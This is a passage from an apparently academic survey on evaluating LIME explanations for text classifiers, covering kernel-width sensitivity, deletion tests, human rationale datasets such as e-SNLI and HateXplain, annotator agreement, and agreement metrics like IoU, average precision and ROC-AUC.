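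Stable explanations are weak evidence that the surrogate describes the model when the sampling width is very narrow. By Tan and colleagues' formula, GLIME-Binomial at σ = 0.25 removes each patch with a probability of about one in nine million, so 400 copies of a 20-patch photograph would almost certainly all be identical to the original. They report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies at this width, but repeated runs on identical copies would agree whatever the model does. At σ = 1, the method removes about 27% of the patches, so stability there is stronger evidence.

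Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of removing parts of it. The result no longer depends on a fill colour, but it describes how the model responds to small changes, which may differ from how it responds when something is missing. Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate how well explanations of correct predictions fitted their intuition. GLIME scored 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96, but these ratings measure only how convincing the explanations are.

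### Other kernel widths and other features

The next check is to repeat the explanation with several kernel widths, such as half and twice the default. If a word's weight changes sign or the word drops far down the ranking, its weight depends on the choice of neighbourhood, and a study should not present the word as the model's reason without stating the kernel width.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed that this can happen even with a very simple model. They analysed a slightly simplified form of LIME for tabular data, in which the model is itself linear. The weight of a feature again estimates the effect of being in the same range as the original, and their formula for it amounts to

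weight = slope × (average value inside the range − average value outside it)

where the slope is the model's own coefficient for that feature, and the averages count nearby samples more. This has a welcome consequence, since a feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero and gets no weight.

However, the second factor is also zero if the range lies exactly in the middle of the weighted sample, because the higher values on one side then cancel the lower values on the other. Changing the kernel width moves the centre of the weighted sample, so it can make a feature disappear from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with ten features and the model 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a width of 1, the two features that mattered got weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second weight vanished. Repeated runs would not have revealed the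 problem, because every run at that width gives the same result.

The formula also implies that the surrogate's output for the original input generally differs from the model's, however many samples LIME draws. The surrogate uses only whether each feature's value is inside or outside a range, which is too little information to reproduce a slope. Garreau and von Luxburg later extended the theory to the package's default method in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). They confirmed that LIME ignores unused features when the model is linear, but found misleading artifacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, such as decision trees.

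The choice of features thus affects the weights as much as the choice of width. In his census study, Patel tested this by training a random forest once to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age group before passing it to the forest. The six conditions used three, five or ten groups, each covering either the same number of years or the same number of people. He compared each resulting change in the weight of age with the change from rerunning LIME on the exact ages with a new seed.

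With three groups of equal width, the weight of age changed 3.2 times as much as it did between reruns, but the median R squared only fell from 0.545 to 0.544. It stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all six conditions. R squared can't show the change in weight because it compares each surrogate with the model's outputs in the same condition, and two surrogates can fit equally well while giving age different weights.

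LIME's weight for age changed by more than the variation between reruns in only two of the six conditions, and in one of those the change was just 1.15 times as large as the variation. KernelSHAP's value for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its variation between reruns across all six conditions. LIME varied more from run to run, which made small effects harder to detect, so these results don't show that it is the more reliable method. The feature rankings hardly changed under either method.

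Patel notes that grouping the ages changed the forest's input, though not the forest itself, and changed the predicted class for between 0.8% and 5.8% of the people. Part of the change in the weights therefore reflects a real change in the model's behaviour.

In text, the corresponding choice is how to divide the input into units, such as words or pieces of words. A stability check should vary the units as well as the seed, because rerunning LIME with the same units can't show how much the explanation depends on them.

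### Models whose features are known

A researcher can test LIME more directly on a model simple enough that the features it uses are known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, and set LIME to give ten words per explanation. On average, LIME found over 90% of the words the model used, for both types of model and both sets of reviews.

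"Why Should I Trust You?" compared LIME with a simpler procedure that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. The simpler procedure did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing only one has no effect. LIME makes copies of the input with many words removed at once, so some copies lack both.

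The theory for text agrees with this result. Mardaoui and Garreau found that, when the kernel is wide, a word's weight is roughly proportional to the model's average output over copies of the text that keep the word, minus the mean of the same average computed for each of the other words. For a linear model based on word frequencies, the weight is about 1.36 times the word's contribution to the model's output. They also tested a decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs with the default settings, LIME gave weight to these three words and almost none to the others. "Food" got the most because it is enough by itself to make the tree output 1.

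*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports that LIME gives sensible results for linear models and simple shape detectors. LIME's weights for smooth models resemble those of integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel as the picture changes from a blank one to the original.

These successes may not carry over to large networks. The models in the recovery test took individual words as inputs and ignored word order, so the units that LIME deleted matched the ones the models used. A language network processes each token in the context of the others, so the evidence may lie in a combination of tokens, to which the surrogate assigns no separate weight. The test models also used at most ten words, so a list of ten could include them all. Such a list would be incomplete for a network that uses a hundred tokens.

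The measure was also lenient. It counted how many of the words used by the model LIME found, and did not penalise extra words or wrong signs. For a model that used four words, LIME could score 100% by listing those four and six irrelevant ones. Comparisons with human rationales often depend on the order of the words in the list, which this test did not examine. Ribeiro and colleagues also tuned LIME's settings and used 15,000 copies per explanation, three times the package's default.

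Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give a theoretical reason to expect success on simple models and doubt it on complex ones. They start with all the models a user considers possible. The model's prediction for one input rules out those that would have predicted something else, and the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation. They call an explanation informative if the remaining models can label other inputs in fewer ways than before.

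They proved that a gradient (the slope of the model's output at the input) is uninformative by this definition if the model could be any differentiable function. Such a function can have a given value and slope at one point and still produce any labels on a finite set of other points. Gradients become informative if the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small everywhere. Similarly, SHAP and anchors are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow ones.

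It is less clear how far this applies to LIME. Günther and colleagues describe LIME as computing a variant of the gradient, but their result covers only explanations derivable from the exact gradient. LIME uses the model's outputs across a neighbourhood, and the gradient at a single point does not determine those outputs. The proofs also concern tabular data and allow functions far more erratic than training would normally produce.

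In practice, users of a large network seldom know how smooth it is. Günther and colleagues suggest that explanations include information about the model's robustness. Reporting the local fit at several widths is a modest step towards this, since it shows how far from the input the weights still predict the model's outputs.

### Deleting the top words

For large models, researchers usually test an explanation by deleting the words it ranks highest and watching the output. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures of this kind for ERASER:

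- **Comprehensiveness** is the probability of the predicted class for the full text minus its probability after the top words have been deleted. A large value means that the model needed those words.
- **Sufficiency** is the probability for the full text minus the probability when only the top words remain. A value near zero means that those words are enough.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how many words are removed or kept, so DeYoung and colleagues average each score over word lists of several lengths. It also helps to compare the scores with those for randomly chosen words, because deleting a fifth of a text may lower the predicted probability no matter which words are deleted.

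For the invented review of the film whose "ending drags", the model's probability of "negative" was 0.88, and LIME's top two words were "drags" at 0.24 and "not" at 0.22. If these weights are accurate, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.42, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.46. If the probability fell only to 0.80, the explanation would have failed the test, perhaps because other words in the review supply the same evidence.

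Sufficiency is harder to interpret here. Keeping only the top two words leaves "not drags", which a reader could take as mild praise. Suppose the classifier gives this fragment a 0.40 probability of being negative, for a poor sufficiency score of 0.48. The explanation may have missed important words, or the deletion may have created a new phrase that the classifier scored correctly.

The main objection to deletion tests is that they change the input in ways other than removing evidence, and the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data. A drop in probability may then show that the classifier handles broken sentences badly, rather than that it relied on the missing words. The same problem affects LIME, which fits its weights to such texts and so may have an advantage in these tests over methods that don't use deletion. A good score shows that LIME's weights predict the effects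 of deletion, but it is weaker evidence about how the model processes an intact sentence.

One could avoid unnatural texts by changing how removed words are replaced. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a word with a fixed or independently drawn value and averaging over the values that are likely given the rest of the input. Using a language model to write fluent replacements is an attempt at the second approach. This approach keeps the copies realistic, but it can assign importance to a word that the model being explained ignores, if that word helps to predict another that the model uses. The two approaches generally produce different explanations when features depend on one another, as words in a sentence do. Patel cites earlier work that describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data, with neither right for every purpose.

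Developers can also deliberately build models for which LIME and similar methods give misleading explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues used deletion differently, to test whether the surrogate predicts when a model's label will change. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and removed them from each review. They then checked whether the surrogate's output correctly implied which labels would change. LIME predicted this better than the three other methods they tried, on all four types of classifier, including support vector machines and random forests that were not restricted to ten words. The test is useful because it checks the weights' signs and sizes together, whereas comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking. It still depends on the same altered texts, so it can't show whether the model treats a complete review in the same way.

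## Recording the reasons people give

To compare a surrogate with people, researchers also need data on the reasons people give. This data depends on how they collect it, much as LIME's weights depend on its settings. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had crowd workers mark the important words in the same 100 film-review sentences under seven different instructions. The average share of words marked ranged from 21% to 45% across the instructions.

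### Ways of recording a reason

Most studies use highlights, the words that an annotator (a person who labels data) marks as supporting a text's label. Highlights are easy to compare with LIME's output, since both select from the words of the text. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, argue that highlighting adds little effort for an annotator who is already choosing a label, because she has to find her reasons anyway. *ER-Test* (2022) describes highlights as expensive. Both can be right, since adding highlights to an existing dataset means paying someone to read every text again. A cheaper substitute is one word list for the whole task, but it marks a listed word wherever it appears, so it treats "good" and "not good" alike.

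Highlights don't record how important each word was. Asking people to rank or grade the words would capture this, and it would suit LIME, which also produces a ranking. But it takes longer, and few people could put the seventh and eighth most important words of a review in a meaningful order. Researchers can instead derive grades from several people's highlights. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) average the marks, so a word that two of three annotators chose gets 0.67. This average measures the share of annotators who chose the word, which may differ from how much it mattered to any of them.

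Free-text reasons can include steps that the original text leaves out. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected written explanations of how two sentences relate. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second an adult walking away empty-handed. The annotator wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Neither sentence mentions using hands, so highlighting words in them could not express this step.

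Free-text reasons are hard to score. Camburu and colleagues compared reasons with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator's reasons scored only 22.5 against those of two others. A model's reasons scored 22.4, yet only about 35% of those the researchers checked by hand were correct. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers who use Camburu and colleagues' dataset for evaluation therefore compare a sample of 50 to 100 human explanations with a system's by hand.

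Eye tracking records where people look and for how long while they read, so it doesn't depend on their ability to report their reasons. It needs special equipment, and the datasets are small. ZuCo, for example, covers 400 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A long look may only mean that a word is rare or confusing, and readers often skip short words such as "not", even though these can change the meaning of a sentence.

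For images, people can draw a box or an outline around the part that matters, but such data is scarce. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) found only one relevant dataset, with 536 boxes for questions about pictures. A box is quick to draw but includes background, so a box around a wolf would also contain some of the snow around it. A marked region also doesn't show whether the person relied on its colour, shape or texture.

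### What the instruction asks

An annotator told to "mark what justifies this label" can stop once she has marked enough to support it, while one told to "mark everything relevant" has to continue to the end of the text. In the invented review from the first section, "drags" might be enough for the first instruction, but the second also requires marking "not interesting". DeYoung and colleagues call the first kind of highlights sufficient and the second kind comprehensive. If the highlights are merely sufficient, a surrogate gets no credit for finding a second cue that the annotator saw but didn't need to mark.

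None of the main datasets was collected by asking people to mark what they thought a model had used. The highlights normally support the dataset's label, so they are a poor standard for explaining a different prediction. This matters most when the model is wrong. When the classifier in Hase and Bansal's test labelled an unfavourable review positive, someone justifying the correct label would have marked "sucks", while someone guessing at the classifier's reasons would have marked "funny".

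Chiang and Lee's workers marked the fewest words when told to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label. Of the words they marked, 10% were stop words, common words such as "the" and "is". Workers marked the most words when shown examples with whole phrases highlighted, and 28% of those were stop words.

The instruction also changed how well explainers matched the annotators. Chiang and Lee measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and kept the best match among three annotators. LIME scored 0.33 under the removal instruction, which asks people to imagine roughly the experiment that LIME performs, and 0.27 with the whole-phrase examples. The change of instruction reversed the ranking of the two gradient methods. Integrated gradients scored higher than the plain gradient under the removal instruction (0.47 to 0.42)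 but lower with the whole-phrase examples (0.34 to 0.41).

Careless work also causes variation. On a set of commonsense questions, workers with approval rates above 80% marked no words in about 17% of their submissions, although the instructions said such submissions would be rejected. Among workers with rates above 95%, the figure was 1.7%. Some people in every group marked only the first word. Chiang and Lee chose reliable workers by hand before comparing instructions, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the differences they found.

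### The main datasets

| Dataset | Text | Average length in tokens | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | pairs of sentences | 27 | 19% |
| Movie Reviews | full film reviews | 835 | 7% |
| CoS-E | multiple-choice questions | 28 | 20% to 43% |
| HateXplain | social media posts | 23 | 23% |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | tweets | 20 | 49% |

The figures for e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and the tweets come from Atanasova and colleagues, and those for HateXplain from Mathew and colleagues. The range for CoS-E comes from Chiang and Lee's new annotations. Counts depend on how one splits the text and which part of the dataset one uses. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reports 25% for e-SNLI and 11% for Movie Reviews.

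**e-SNLI** contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Annotators received the label, highlighted the essential words and then wrote a reason using at least half of them. For contradictions, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence, but for neutral pairs they were allowed to highlight words only in the second. Any weight that an explainer gives to the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore counts as a disagreement, even if the model relied on that sentence. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged annotators to focus on what was not obvious and skip parts that the two sentences shared, though a model could reasonably use such repetition.

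Annotators for the original Movie Reviews dataset marked supporting passages but did not have to find them all. DeYoung and colleagues later hired two fluent English speakers to mark all the evidence in part of the collection. The dataset name therefore covers both highlights that may be incomplete and highlights meant to be exhaustive.

*Explain Yourself!* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced **CoS-E**, a dataset of commonsense questions with highlights and free-text reasons. Workers saw the correct answer and marked the words in the question that justified it, but much of the justification often lies outside the question. For example, workers had to justify "bus depot" as the place where you would find people standing in a line outside. They needed to know about buses to see why, and could mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both.

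HateXplain has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. When the majority label was hate speech or offensive, but not when it was normal, two or three people then highlighted words that could justify it. Mathew and colleagues tried to use the original annotators for this but could not always do so, so some people may have been justifying a label they had rejected.

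**Tweet Sentiment Extraction** comes from a Kaggle competition, and its highlights mark the part of each tweet that supports the sentiment label. On average, about half of a tweet is highlighted, so even randomly chosen words would often match the highlights. Neutral tweets probably raise the average, because they contain no sentiment to mark and the highlight may cover nearly the whole text.

### How far annotators agree

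If two people each mark a few words of a long text, they will agree about most words simply because they left most of them unmarked. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same marks were distributed at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, whereas Cohen's kappa compares two annotators at a time.

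In the invented 14-word review, the reader underlined "not", "interesting" and "drags". Suppose a second reader underlines "not interesting" and "the ending drags". They disagree about two words, so Dₒ is 2/14, or 0.14. Of their 28 decisions, 8 are marks and 20 are not. The chance that two decisions drawn at random differ is 2 × 8 × 20 / (28 × 27), or 0.42. Alpha is therefore about 0.66, although the readers agree on 86% of the words.

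Disagreement of this kind limits an explainer's score. A list identical to the first reader's has a Jaccard index of 1 with her words and 0.6 with the second reader's, an average of 0.8. No other list has a higher average. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average overlap of 0.35 between annotators on HateXplain, so the limit there would be much lower. An explainer with an index of 0.35 against one annotator would match her about as well as another annotator does.

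Many studies avoid the problem by merging the highlights into one standard, which an explainer could in principle match perfectly. But the standard depends on the method of merging. In one post that Muscato and colleagues discuss, three people marked six, eight and five words. The merged standard has four words if it keeps only those that all three marked, six if it keeps those that at least two marked, and nine if it keeps every marked word. Only the annotator who called the post offensive rather than hate speech marked "idiot", so a majority vote removes that word and, with it, the evidence for her reading.

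Mihaila and colleagues report alphas of 0.64 for CoLA, a set of sentences judged for grammatical acceptability; 0.84 for SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank; and 0.46 for HateXplain. These figures are less comparable than they look. In the main text, they describe two people independently labelling the CoLA and SST-2 test sets, but in the appendix they describe two people checking highlights that a language model had produced. People who start from the same suggestions will probably agree more than people who start from unmarked text, so the figures of 0.64 and 0.84 may overstate how much readers agree.

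The 0.46 that Mathew and colleagues report probably measures agreement about labels, because they give it while describing how annotators voted on each post's label and compare it with figures from earlier hate speech datasets. Muscato and colleagues give separate alphas for HateXplain, 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. On a Portuguese dataset that two experts annotated, the values were 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

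DeYoung and colleagues report kappas of 0.71 for Movie Reviews and 0.74 for e-SNLI, but they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks, which raises the result. For example, the two readers of the invented review have a kappa of 0.66 with each other, but an average of 0.83 with the set of words that both marked.

Training can raise agreement too. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech dataset, annotators agreed more after they attended extra guidance sessions and marked the texts again. Some of the gain, however, may come from teaching people a shared convention that untrained readers would not follow. Repeat marking can also show how consistent each person is. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) had three annotators mark three items again several weeks later.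 If a person's own choices change a lot between sessions, an explainer can hardly be expected to reproduce them.

*Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared variation between human readers with variation between models. Several readers highlighted ten French press texts, and equivalent copies of a language model classified the same texts as news or opinion. The researchers explained the models with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network to give each token a score. People marked fewer and longer passages, while the relevance scores were spread over many separate tokens. People agreed with each other most about the top words, but the models agreed more when all tokens were counted. People were also more consistent on opinion pieces, while the models were more consistent on news.

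The models' explanations were not systematically more variable than the human ones. When the relevance scores were converted into a few categories like those in the human data, they matched the human highlights more closely, though the models' predictions stayed the same. So some of the apparent mismatch came from comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no mark. Ten texts are too few to show how general these patterns are, and the study did not use LIME.

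### Whose reasons they are

Some disagreement is between social groups. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected highlights from 744 people in six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). The texts came from CoS-E and two sentiment datasets. Participants chose the labels themselves, because people often make mistakes when explaining other people's choices. To separate differences in reasons from differences in labels, the researchers compared only texts on which all six groups had chosen the same label.

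Highlights still differed between groups, with those of White annotators on average closer to everyone else's and those of young Black annotators further away, especially on sentiment. The researchers then compared the highlights with explanations of 16 language models. The explanations generally matched the highlights of older and White annotators best. The average score for the match was 0.29 out of 1, and the average gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, which could change the ranking of two explainers with similar scores.

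The study has only one annotation per group for each text, so a difference between groups on any single text could be a difference between individuals. The explanations came from attention and gradient methods, so it is unclear whether LIME would show the same gaps. Even so, a dataset whose annotators mostly come from one group would hide such differences, and its merged highlights would represent that group's reasons.

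### Whether highlights are enough for the label

If highlights contain a person's reasons, they should be enough to reach the label. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets by giving classifiers only the highlighted words. The highlights were often insufficient by the usual measure, the change in the model's probability. In one example, the task was to check when the album *No Way Out* was released, but the annotator had not marked the album's title. People can also leave out repeated evidence, as when an annotator marked only one of two insults in a comment.

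Probability is a stricter test than accuracy, because a model may become less confident without changing its answer. When Carton and colleagues measured accuracy, highlights did well on Movie Reviews and two other datasets, had mixed results on e-SNLI and did poorly on sentiment sentences and personal attacks. Also training the classifier on highlighted words improved accuracy on four of the six datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI.

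That improvement may exaggerate how much the words convey. Annotators marked close to 40% of the tokens in e-SNLI pairs where one sentence implies the other, but 16% in neutral pairs, where they could highlight only the second sentence. A classifier trained on highlights could learn to predict the label partly from their position. The sentiment result has a different weakness, because an algorithm derived those highlights from people's scores for phrases. The tests also used models rather than people to predict the labels, so they don't show whether a person could do the same.

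### What highlights leave out

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviews research from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to one another. Everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened rather than another, even if nobody states the alternative. Highlights don't record which alternative the annotator had in mind.

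In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child on a swing, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The pair is neutral rather than a contradiction because the scene fits the second sentence. It is neutral rather than an implication because the woman may not be the child's mother, which is the reason the annotator gave. LIME's weights for "neutral" don't separate these two contrasts, because they track only changes in the probability of "neutral", not which of the other two labels gains or loses.

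Miller also found that people select a few causes from the many that contributed. The reader of the invented review did not highlight "great", which LIME counted as evidence against "negative". Because highlights mark only evidence for the label, they can't show whether she considered "great" irrelevant or evidence against "negative".

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue that local approximations resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. A surrogate is a simplification that is reliable within a certain range, and its user needs to know that range. An everyday explanation answers a question from a particular person, who can then ask another. On this view, a surrogate could be a good approximation without being the kind of explanation people give each other, and comparing it with highlights doesn't test for that difference.

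Researchers who use highlights can reply that they are testing only the choice of evidence. This is reasonable, because an explanation that ranks "film" above "drags" differs from what a reader would say, whatever contrast she had in mind. The defence works best for two-label sentiment tasks, where "negative" has only one alternative, and less well for e-SNLI, where the right evidence depends on the contrast.

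## Scoring the agreement

A researcher who has a weight for every word of a text and a person's highlights for the same text still has to score how well the two agree. The available measures can give very different scores. For the invented film review from the first section, the same weights and highlights score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.94, depending on the measure.

That review has 14 words. LIME's weights toward "negative" were 0.24 for "drags", 0.22 for "not", 0.05 for "but", −0.04 for "interesting" and −0.12 for "great", and the other nine words had weights close to zero. The reader underlined "not", "interesting" and "drags".

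### Comparing two sets of words

The simplest approach is to cut LIME's ranking down to a short list and count the words it shares with the highlights. If M is the set of words the person marked and E the set the explainer picked, intersection over union (IoU) is

IoU = |M ∩ E| / |M ∪ E|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard index from the stability tests, but here it compares a LIME run with a reader's list of words instead of with another run. LIME's top three words are "drags", "not" and "but". Two of them are also on the reader's list, and the two lists contain four distinct words, so the IoU is 0.5.

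Token F1 combines precision, the share of the explainer's words that the person marked, with recall, the share of the person's words that the explainer picked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|M ∩ E| / (|M| + |E|)

In the example, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. For a single text, IoU = F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures rank explainers the same way, but F1 is higher unless both are 0 or 1. An IoU of 0.5 in one paper and an F1 of 0.67 in another can therefore describe the same result.

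IoU and token F1 suit explainers that make a yes-or-no selection. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), for example, uses token F1 for such selections but a ranking measure for graded scores. LIME gives graded scores, so someone has to choose how many words to keep:

- Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, keep the same share of every text, set to the average share that people marked in the dataset. This is simple but penalises an explainer whenever a person marked unusually few or many words. If she marked two words and the explainer must pick five, the IoU can't exceed 0.4.
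- *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) includes a version of token F1 that keeps as many words as the person marked in that text. A perfect score is then always possible, but the explainer gets the right length for free.
- *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) matches the person's count for IoU, and reports precision, recall and F1 for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words. Several lengths show whether a result depends on the cutoff.

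### Comparing a ranking with the highlights

Ranking measures need no cutoff. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each word the person marked, counting from the top of the explainer's list. In the review, "drags" and "not" rank first and second, so the precision at both is 1. "Interesting" ranks thirteenth because its weight is negative, and the precision there is 3/13. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/13) / 3, or 0.74. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this score over all texts.

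ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler meaning than its name. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher weight than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half:

ROC-AUC = (pairs in which the marked word is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The review has 3 × 11 = 33 pairs of one marked and one unmarked word. "Drags" and "not" each rank above all 11 unmarked words, while "interesting" ranks above only "great", so the score is 23/33, or 0.70.

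Precision-recall AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the list of top-ranked words gets longer. Average precision is one way of computing this area. It suits sparse highlights better than ROC-AUC does because it depends more on the top of the list. For example, the average review in Movie Reviews has 835 words, 56 of them marked. If an explainer ranked 56 irrelevant words first and the 56 marked words next, a ten-word explanation would contain no marked words. The ROC-AUC would still be 0.93, because the marked words rank above most of the others, but the average precision would be 0.31 and the IoU for the top 56 words would be 0.

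ROC-AUC makes datasets easier to compare because random weights score 0.5 whatever the length of the text or the share marked. But it is undefined if a person marked everything or nothing. Average precision has a related problem with neutral tweets, where the highlight may cover nearly the whole text, so that almost any ranking scores close to 1.

Software adds another source of variation. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on the same predictions of cell type and got six different values for the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. The tools join the points of the curve differently, and their results can differ especially widely when many items have the same score. This matters for LIME because a ten-word explanation gives every other word a weight of zero, so all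 those words are tied.

Suppose LIME keeps only "drags" and "not" in the example, leaving twelve words tied at zero. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a popular Python library, uses the formula

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the n-th threshold. The result is 0.74. Joining the same points with straight lines gives 0.87. scikit-learn's documentation warns that the straight-line method can be too optimistic, and Chen and colleagues advise against it when there are ties. They also recommend reporting the tool, its version and its method.

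Researchers should also score each text separately and then average the scores. Pooling all the words of a dataset into one ranking compares weights from different reviews, and LIME's weights tend to be larger in reviews where deleting words changes the classifier's output more.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Muscato and colleagues trained versions of a hate speech classifier on human highlights merged in different ways, then compared each version's attention with the human highlights. A version trained on majority highlights scored 0.141 on an IoU-based measure and 0.745 on precision-recall AUC. A version trained on every word anyone had marked scored 0.495 and 0.239, respectively. Across their HateXplain results, the correlation between the two measures was 0.01.

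### Signs and the explained class

All the ranking scores so far used signed weights for "negative", the label that the highlights support. The review "not good film" shows why the choice of label matters. Suppose a person marks "not" and "good" as her reason for calling it negative. With all masks weighted equally, the weights toward "negative" are +0.5 for "not", −0.1 for "good" and 0 for "film". With the narrow kernel, they are +0.8, +0.2 and 0. If the explanation were for "positive" instead, the signs would be reversed in both cases.

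| Weights compared with the highlights | Average precision | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All masks equal, "negative" explained | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| All masks equal, "positive" explained | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| All masks equal, absolute values | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow kernel, "negative" explained | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow kernel, "positive" explained | 0.58 | 0 |
| Narrow kernel, absolute values | 1 | 1 |

With equal masks and "negative" explained, "film" ranks above "good", so one of the two pairs is in the wrong order and the ROC-AUC is 0.5. The narrow kernel ranks both marked words first, which gives a ROC-AUC of 1. Explaining the wrong class reverses that ranking and lowers the ROC-AUC to 0, though the classifier, the fit and the highlights are unchanged. A ROC-AUC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the explained class before drawing conclusions about the explainer. The check is also worth doing when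 the score looks ordinary, because with equal masks the same mistake changes neither number.

Taking absolute values removes the problem for two classes, because reversing a weight's sign doesn't change its size. It also changes the question to which words affected the output in either direction. Under equal masks, "good" counts as a success even though the surrogate treats it as evidence against "negative". This is defensible because the person marked "good" only as part of "not good", and a highlight doesn't record a direction.

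In the longer review, absolute values raise the average precision from 0.74 to 0.87 and the ROC-AUC from 0.70 to 0.94, because "interesting" moves from thirteenth place to fifth. But "great" also moves from last place to third, and a reader would probably find the explanation worse with "great" among the main reasons for a negative label. Absolute values can also lower the score if the annotator left a lot of strong evidence against the label unmarked. Signed weights fit the usual instruction to mark what supports the label, while absolute values make more sense when annotators have marked everything relevant.

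The right class to explain is less obvious when the classifier is wrong. Atanasova and colleagues explain the dataset's label, which the highlights support. Heyen and colleagues explain the predicted class, which is what a user normally wants to understand. For the "Pretty much sucks" review that Hase and Bansal's classifier called positive, explaining "negative" would rank "sucks" first, as most readers would, whereas explaining "positive" would rank it last. Explaining the dataset's label therefore gives good agreement on a wrong prediction, while explaining the predicted class gives poor agreement even if it accurately explains the error.

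Software can make the choice of class harder to overlook. In DIANNA, a package that includes LIME, the user has to pass the class as an argument.

### One name, two measures

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, report mean average precision, as Atanasova and colleagues do, but calculate a different quantity. Their annotators rank the important words instead of just marking them, and a word counts as a match only if the explainer gives it the same rank as the annotator did.

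In the paper's worked example, the text is "The movie was absolutely fantastic, fascinating, and delightful." The person's ranking is "fantastic", "fascinating", "absolutely", "delightful", "movie". The explainer's ranking is the same except that the last two words are swapped. The first three positions match, each with a precision of 1, and the last two don't, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Standard average precision would be 1.0, because the person chose all five of the explainer's top words.

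The exact-position rule gives odd results for other orders. If the explainer ranks the person's last word first and keeps the rest in order, every word is in a new position and the score is 0. The table adds a simple alternative, the share of word pairs that the person and the explainer put in the same order.

| Explainer's order of the same five words | Exact-position rule | Standard average precision | Pairs in the same order |
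|---|---|---|---|
| Last two swapped | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Last word moved to the front | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Random order, on average | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The 0.12 is the average expected contribution of the five positions. With five words, the word in position k has a 1/5 chance of matching and a 1/20 chance of matching along with a particular earlier word, so the expected contribution of position k is (1/5 + (k − 1)/20) / k. These contributions add up to 0.59, and dividing by five gives 0.12.

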